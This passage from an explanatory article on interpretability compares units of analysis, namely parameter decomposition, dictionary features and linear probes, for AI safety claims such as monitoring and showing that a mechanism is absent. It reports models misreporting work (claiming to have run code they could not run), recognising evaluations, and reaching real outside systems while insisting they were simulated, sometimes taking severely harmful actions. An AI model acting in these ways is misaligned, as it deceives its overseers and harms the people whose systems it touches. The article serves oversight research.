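The original method uses a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, which an analyst can later combine into full components. In the language model described next, the larger MLP matrices have 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million, while a subcomponent of the same shape needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

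At the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They train a second network to give each subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every token. They then replace each weight matrix with

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

The number r_c can take any value from 0 to 1. An important subcomponent (g = 1) stays fully on, while an unimportant one (g = 0) may be on, off or anywhere in between. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of these values. Training tests random combinations, as well as combinations found by a separate search for those that change the output most.

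This demand rules out a kind of cheating that the three original demands allow. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that has a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduces the network's output on that text alone. One further component makes the sum correct. This decomposition is a lookup table, like the one in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, and reveals nothing about how the network works. It does not meet the new demand, because switching the other components back on would ruin the output.

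Their full objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁(error under the worst combinations) + β₂(error under random combinations) + β₃(total importance) + β₄(frequency penalty) + β₅(difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents)

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents the team provided, and each token needed 205 on average. The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

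| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The sum of the subcomponents is therefore close to the original model, but keeping only the few that count as important for each token loses much of what the model learned. A search for harmful combinations of changes, restricted to the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, can also disrupt the model's predictions. After 20 steps of search, the predictions differed from the original by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.2, compared with 67.2 for deleting every weight matrix. Some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents evidently matter, at least in combination.

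The method requires a lot of computation even for a model this small. The eight layers of the network that estimates importance contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation substantially by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts.

### What still sets the granularity

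Dictionary methods leave the number of units to the analyst, and parameter decomposition removes that choice. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. (The 10,000 above comes from a different threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use.) In transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that imitates what an MLP block computes, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

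That experiment changed only the number of subcomponents available, so it doesn't show what happens when the penalties change. One of the team's theoretical examples suggests that the penalties can matter a great deal. In this example, a network has 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the weights of the eight circuits in each group add up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore have 8 pieces or 64. The penalty on total importance is the same for both, because each input needs one piece either way.

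The frequency penalty breaks the tie between 8 and 64 pieces in favor of 64. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens of a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If each of the eight circuits in a group is active once, this expression is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for a single piece covering the group, and totals 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 for eight separate pieces. The team introduced the penalty after noticing that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

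The relative size of the penalties matters as well. Return to the five features, and suppose that each piece an input needs costs A, plus R for each unit of its rank. Features 1 and 2 occur together in a share q of the inputs that contain either. Separate pieces then cost (1 + q)(A + R) on average. A merged piece has rank two and costs A + 2R every time, which is cheaper when

q > R / (A + R)

If A and R are equal, the two features should share a piece when they occur together more than half the time. If R is nine times A, they should share one only when they occur together more than 90% of the time. The shortest description of the same network on the same data therefore has a different number of parts in the two cases.

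Bushnaq and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they group subcomponents into full components. A setting called α balances the number of components against their complexity, and they acknowledge that they did not tune it carefully. They mostly interpret the subcomponents individually, but requiring each to have rank one also fixes part of the granularity in advance. They say they lack a principled measure of how simple a computation is, and that their penalties are only stand-ins for one.

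The strictness of the ablation test also affects how many parts a mechanism seems to have. Given "The princess lost", the language model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction. The stricter search, which included harmful combinations in the test, kept 150 subcomponents. The easier search, which just switched off everything outside the circuit, kept six.

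| Circuit | Probability of "her", circuit only | Probability of "her", harmful combination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents give a higher probability than the whole model, so they would score well on an ordinary faithfulness test. They form two understandable paths, one that carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and one that uses the verb to predict a pronoun. But the second column shows that the prediction also depends on how the rest of the network behaves.

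The strictest possible test could rule out a short and useful description, because an adversary can exploit tiny, random interactions between parts that play almost no role in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only enough robustness for the ablations and inputs that an analyst is likely to care about. Not all methods require the pieces to add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for directions in the weights but reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights themselves.

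Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a future version train the importance network to identify which subcomponents to drop as an analyst accepts more error. This might make the remaining choice explicit, since the same decomposition could then give either a short, approximate account of a prediction or a long, accurate one.

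## Which unit a safety argument can rest on

A short, approximate account of a network may be enough for one safety argument and useless for another. Developers can use evidence from a model's internals to support at least four claims: that a monitor will detect when the model enters a bad state, that a dangerous capability is gone, that the model contains no harmful mechanism, and that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to new situations.

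### What each claim requires

A monitor needs a unit whose activity differs between bad cases and ordinary ones, but the unit doesn't have to cause the behaviour. The monitor also needs high sensitivity (the share of bad cases it flags) without raising more false alarms than people can handle.

Removing a capability does depend on finding the units that cause it. Those units have to be specific to the capability, so that deleting them spares other abilities, and they have to include every part of the network that could perform it on its own. The capability also has to stay lost after further training, which reversed most of the unlearning in some of the experiments described earlier.

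A safety argument that a network contains no harmful mechanism requires units that together describe all of the network's computation. If the units leave some of it out, a harmful mechanism could be in the part they miss, however well researchers understand the units they have.

To predict behaviour in new situations, a developer needs units that control the behaviour in the same way on new inputs and after more training. Prediction is harder than monitoring because a monitor only has to recognise a bad state when it occurs.

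| Claim | What the units must provide | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor will notice a bad state | Sensitivity with few false alarms | New examples with known labels |
| A capability is gone | Specificity, every copy of the capability, stability under training | Deletion followed by retraining |
| A harmful mechanism is absent | Completeness | A search for mechanisms that someone planted in secret |
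| Behaviour will carry over | A causal role that stays the same | Predictions made before the new situation arises |

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model behaves dangerously whenever direction p or direction q is active in one of its layers. A third direction, r, has no effect on later layers. All three are active on test inputs that trigger the behaviour, but only q is active in some new situation.

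| Unit | Detects the behaviour in tests | Deleting it stops the behaviour in tests | Detects the behaviour in the new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Yes | No | No |
| p | Yes | No, because q remains | No |
| q | Yes | No, because p remains | Yes |
| p and q together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In tests, monitoring any one direction detects the mechanism perfectly, but deleting that direction alone doesn't disable it. Deleting p and q together disables it in those tests, but this doesn't show that the mechanism is absent, because the layer may contain a fourth direction that no test activated.

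In the trained motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues, as with r, removing the most informative directions hardly changed accuracy. Deleting a much larger unit, such as a whole layer, may well remove a capability, but it removes much else too. Li and Subramani point out that model editing and safety interventions both assume that circuits are modular, but the component circuits they studied mostly were not.

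### Detecting harmful intent

Monitoring is the claim for which researchers have compared units most directly. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features help to detect prompts in which a user wants to do harm. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes

score = w · x + b

Here x is a layer's activity, and training sets w and b from labelled examples. The probe can use any direction in the layer. A probe on dictionary features applies the same formula to the features' activity, but is usually limited to a few features. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with fewer features is less able to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

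They trained the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. Another 1,014 examples were of the same kind, and 3,850 came from other datasets and used unfamiliar wording. Some prompts contained a disguised harmful request, and others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as synonyms for its key words.

The next table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The last two columns show how much performance fell when a probe used a dictionary's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself.

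| Examples | Probe on the whole layer | Loss with Google's published dictionary | Loss after fine-tuning the dictionary on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New, same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New, different kind | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The activity x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so a probe on the reconstruction does not use e. Leaving out e made little difference on familiar kinds of prompt, but on unfamiliar ones the loss with the published dictionary was about 27 times larger. Testing on an ordinary test set would therefore have revealed little of this loss.

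A loss of 0.048 looks small, but it could ruin a monitor. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal curves with equal spread, and that the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. Then

sensitivity = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 3.09)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| AUROC | Sensitivity | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
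|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 900 | 999 |
| 0.951 | 23% | 227 | 999 |

Real scores may not follow normal curves at the extremes, where a monitor operates, so a developer would have to measure the sensitivity directly. But even a monitor with an almost perfect AUROC can raise more false alarms than true ones when bad cases are rare.

Probes on the features themselves also did worse. A probe on the best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the whole-layer probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chats closed only about half the gap.

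The dictionary did help improve the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. The team removed such differences before the comparison, so the whole-layer probe benefited from the dictionary too.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested many more datasets under conditions that should favour dictionary features, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. They also tested whether the features add anything to existing methods, which is fairer than asking whether they outperform those methods on their own. Combinations of methods that included dictionary probes did not consistently beat combinations without them. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor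 guide to its usefulness.

One exception concerns misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for dictionary features when they took each feature's highest activity in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage does not hold consistently against probes that use attention to combine information across tokens.

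### Why the features lose

The DeepMind team could not tell why the features did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant concepts, or represent accidental differences as clearly as real ones.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes that use few features might not generalise better than ordinary probes. On this view, the result is evidence against the idea that simple classifiers built from understandable concepts generalise well, but it is little evidence about the quality of the dictionary.

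Another participant in the discussion with Marks suggested that the model may have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical. A feature could track that concept perfectly and still predict the researchers' labels less accurately than a probe fitted to them. The researchers' labels matter for monitoring, but the model's own concept may be more useful for predicting what the model will do. A better test of the feature would then be whether it predicts a refusal when the model has read only part of the prompt. If this is right, monitoring and prediction may require different units.

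### Deception is several targets

Researchers can label harmful intent by writing or choosing the user's prompt, whereas labels for deception depend on what they think the model was trying to do. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied probes for deception in 2025. Smith and colleagues report that whole-layer probes also beat dictionary probes at detecting deception.

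*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that dictionary features offer little advantage. It compared them with the full activity of a single layer, about two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B. The features usually did as well or slightly worse. They improved some scores in tests that put the model under pressure involving harm, where they seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

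The choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of unit. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of instructions, one calling for honesty and one for deception. Which pair they used explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that a developer could reach it, but only if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect.

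A linear probe can also fail because a new situation combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes this failure to superposition. For example, suppose five features have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and a probe detects feature 1 by measuring activity along that feature's direction.

| Active features | Feature 1 present? | Probe score |
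|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 or 5 alone | No | 0.31 |
| 3 or 4 alone | No | −0.81 |
| None | No | 0 |
| 1 and 3, or 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.19 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the probe makes no mistakes if only one feature is active at a time. But it misses feature 1 when feature 3 or 4 is also active, and no other linear probe can classify all these cases correctly. The average of the activity for "1 and 3" and "1 and 4" lies on the line between the activity for "none" and that for "2 and 5". A probe that correctly scores "none" and "2 and 5" below its threshold must also score this average below it, so it must miss feature 1 in at least one of "1 and 3" and "1 and 4".

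*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders also failed to recover the underlying features under superposition, but that sparse coding, which works out the active features separately for each input, succeeded. This is some reason not to give up on features, although the extra computation could be a problem for a monitor that has to read every token.

For monitoring, probes on a whole layer have the best record so far, if the developer has the right kind of examples. But their success at monitoring doesn't justify deleting the direction they use. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one researcher reported that linear probes classified well but that steering or ablating along their directions didn't work. The researcher reported that the difference between the two classes' average activity worked for both classifying and intervening.

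### How Anthropic has used evidence from internals

Anthropic's recent reports rely on a different unit, the model's whole activity vector at one token. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests with a natural language autoencoder, which turns this vector into a description in words. This means the analyst doesn't have to choose between neurons and directions or pick a dictionary size, but the wording of the description still divides the activity into concepts.

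A second Claude model used this tool to review transcripts and find places where the decoded activity differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a game strategy, although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions of those tokens included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript shows that no run took place, but only the tool's descriptions suggest that the model represented the claim as false.

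In another case, an automated test put the model in conversation with a simulated user over many simulated months. The user had become heavily dependent on the model, which handled this well and kept directing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the tool correctly described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". This weakens the case that the model would behave as well with real users, because a model that represents a conversation as a test might behave differently outside one.

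Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment. The method can't support much more than that, because the transcripts came mostly from an early snapshot of the model and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them. They can help explain known bad behaviour, but they can't show how often the tool would detect a bad state in ordinary use or raise a false alarm.

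*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes similar evidence. Representations of rule violation and concealment were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of either.

Examining model internals contributed less when Anthropic investigated actual failures. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests the models had been told were simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Analyses of its activity "weakly suggested" that some of these statements did not match its internal state.

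A behavioural experiment was more informative. The researchers edited the evidence the model saw, then restarted it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The incidents also show how hard the fourth claim is to support. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

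Anthropic's overall judgement also changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe very low but not fully negligible. In June 2026, the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still described the alignment risk as very low (Anthropic, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

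### Arguing that a mechanism is absent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to a claim of absence. The third of the eight main claims in its misalignment argument is that unknown severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of these is a claim to have listed the model's mechanisms and found no harmful one. Evidence from the model's internals fits best under the alignment assessment, where the later system card places it.

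The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could assess whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they did not examine the models' activity or weights, so the review adds no independent evidence from inside the models.

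Anthropic also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Neither claim depends on a mechanism being absent. A harmful tendency poses less risk in a model too weak to act on it. But an argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable, whereas evidence that a particular model lacked the tendency would not.

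How much a failed search for a mechanism should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find it. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and s the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Chance of finding an existing mechanism | Probability that it exists after a failed search |
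|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

With dictionary features, s can't exceed the chance that the dictionary covers the mechanism. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could list. If coverage of harmful mechanisms were similar and every mechanism needed its own feature, reading all the features perfectly would only reduce the probability from 10% to 4.3%.

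Researchers could estimate s by training harmful mechanisms into a model and checking whether someone else's search finds them. But a planted mechanism might be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so this could overestimate s. No unit yet supports a strong claim that a large model has no harmful mechanisms. Weight components come closest in principle, because they have to add up to the original weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only a very small language model.

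### Which unit to trust

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, favour choosing the unit by its usefulness. They argue that researchers can debug a failure or detect deception without finding all of a model's "true features", and they doubt that such features exist. They reason that dictionaries should already make something new possible if they will eventually help with ambitious tasks. After several negative results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploration.

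This approach suits monitoring, where researchers can measure success. It helps less when nobody can collect the right examples. Marks gives the example of a model that tells people whatever they already believe. On any question where the model and the person agree, its answer is the same as that of a model that says what it believes itself. He thinks much of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, where researchers can't use the available data to isolate the process they want to oversee.

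Marks worked on an example of this kind, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues had no labelled data that separated gender from profession, so they inspected the classifier's features and switched off those that seemed to represent gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that this refutes the general argument.

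Other researchers want to find the network's true parts first. A complete list of a model's mechanisms would allow what Marks calls "enumerative safety", in which people check the whole list for anything dangerous. Only this approach aims directly to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, so it still has a purpose despite its present failures. Marks doubts that exhaustive, exact interpretability would be worth much more than an approximate kind. That may be true for monitoring or for removing a known concept, but an approximate list could omit a dangerous mechanism.

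A third approach starts from concepts and works down. He et al. describe one version, representation engineering, which locates a concept such as honesty in a model's activity and edits it. They trace it to the Hopfieldian view of the brain described earlier. The success of linear probes supports the method, which doesn't need a full account of the network. But it can only find concepts that the analyst thinks to look for, and the results on deception suggest that one word may correspond to several directions.

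He and colleagues recommend combining levels of analysis, so that findings at one level constrain explanations at the others. For deception, they would first ask what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs lead to it. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and finally which layers, heads or neurons carry those representations. They say much of the existing work has concentrated on the last step. A probe for deception is hard to evaluate without an agreed definition of deception.

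The value of agreement between methods depends on the claim. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of bad cases and raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1% |
| Either monitor is enough | 96% | 2% |
| Both monitors must agree | 64% | 0.01% |

Requiring two monitors to agree makes an accusation against a model more credible, but it also lets more bad cases through. A developer who wants to argue that nothing is wrong should therefore take an alarm from either monitor seriously. The second monitor adds nothing if both miss exactly the same cases. Two probes trained on the same examples could easily miss the same cases, even if one reads neurons and the other reads dictionary features. This is less likely with a probe and an experiment that edits the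 evidence given to the model.
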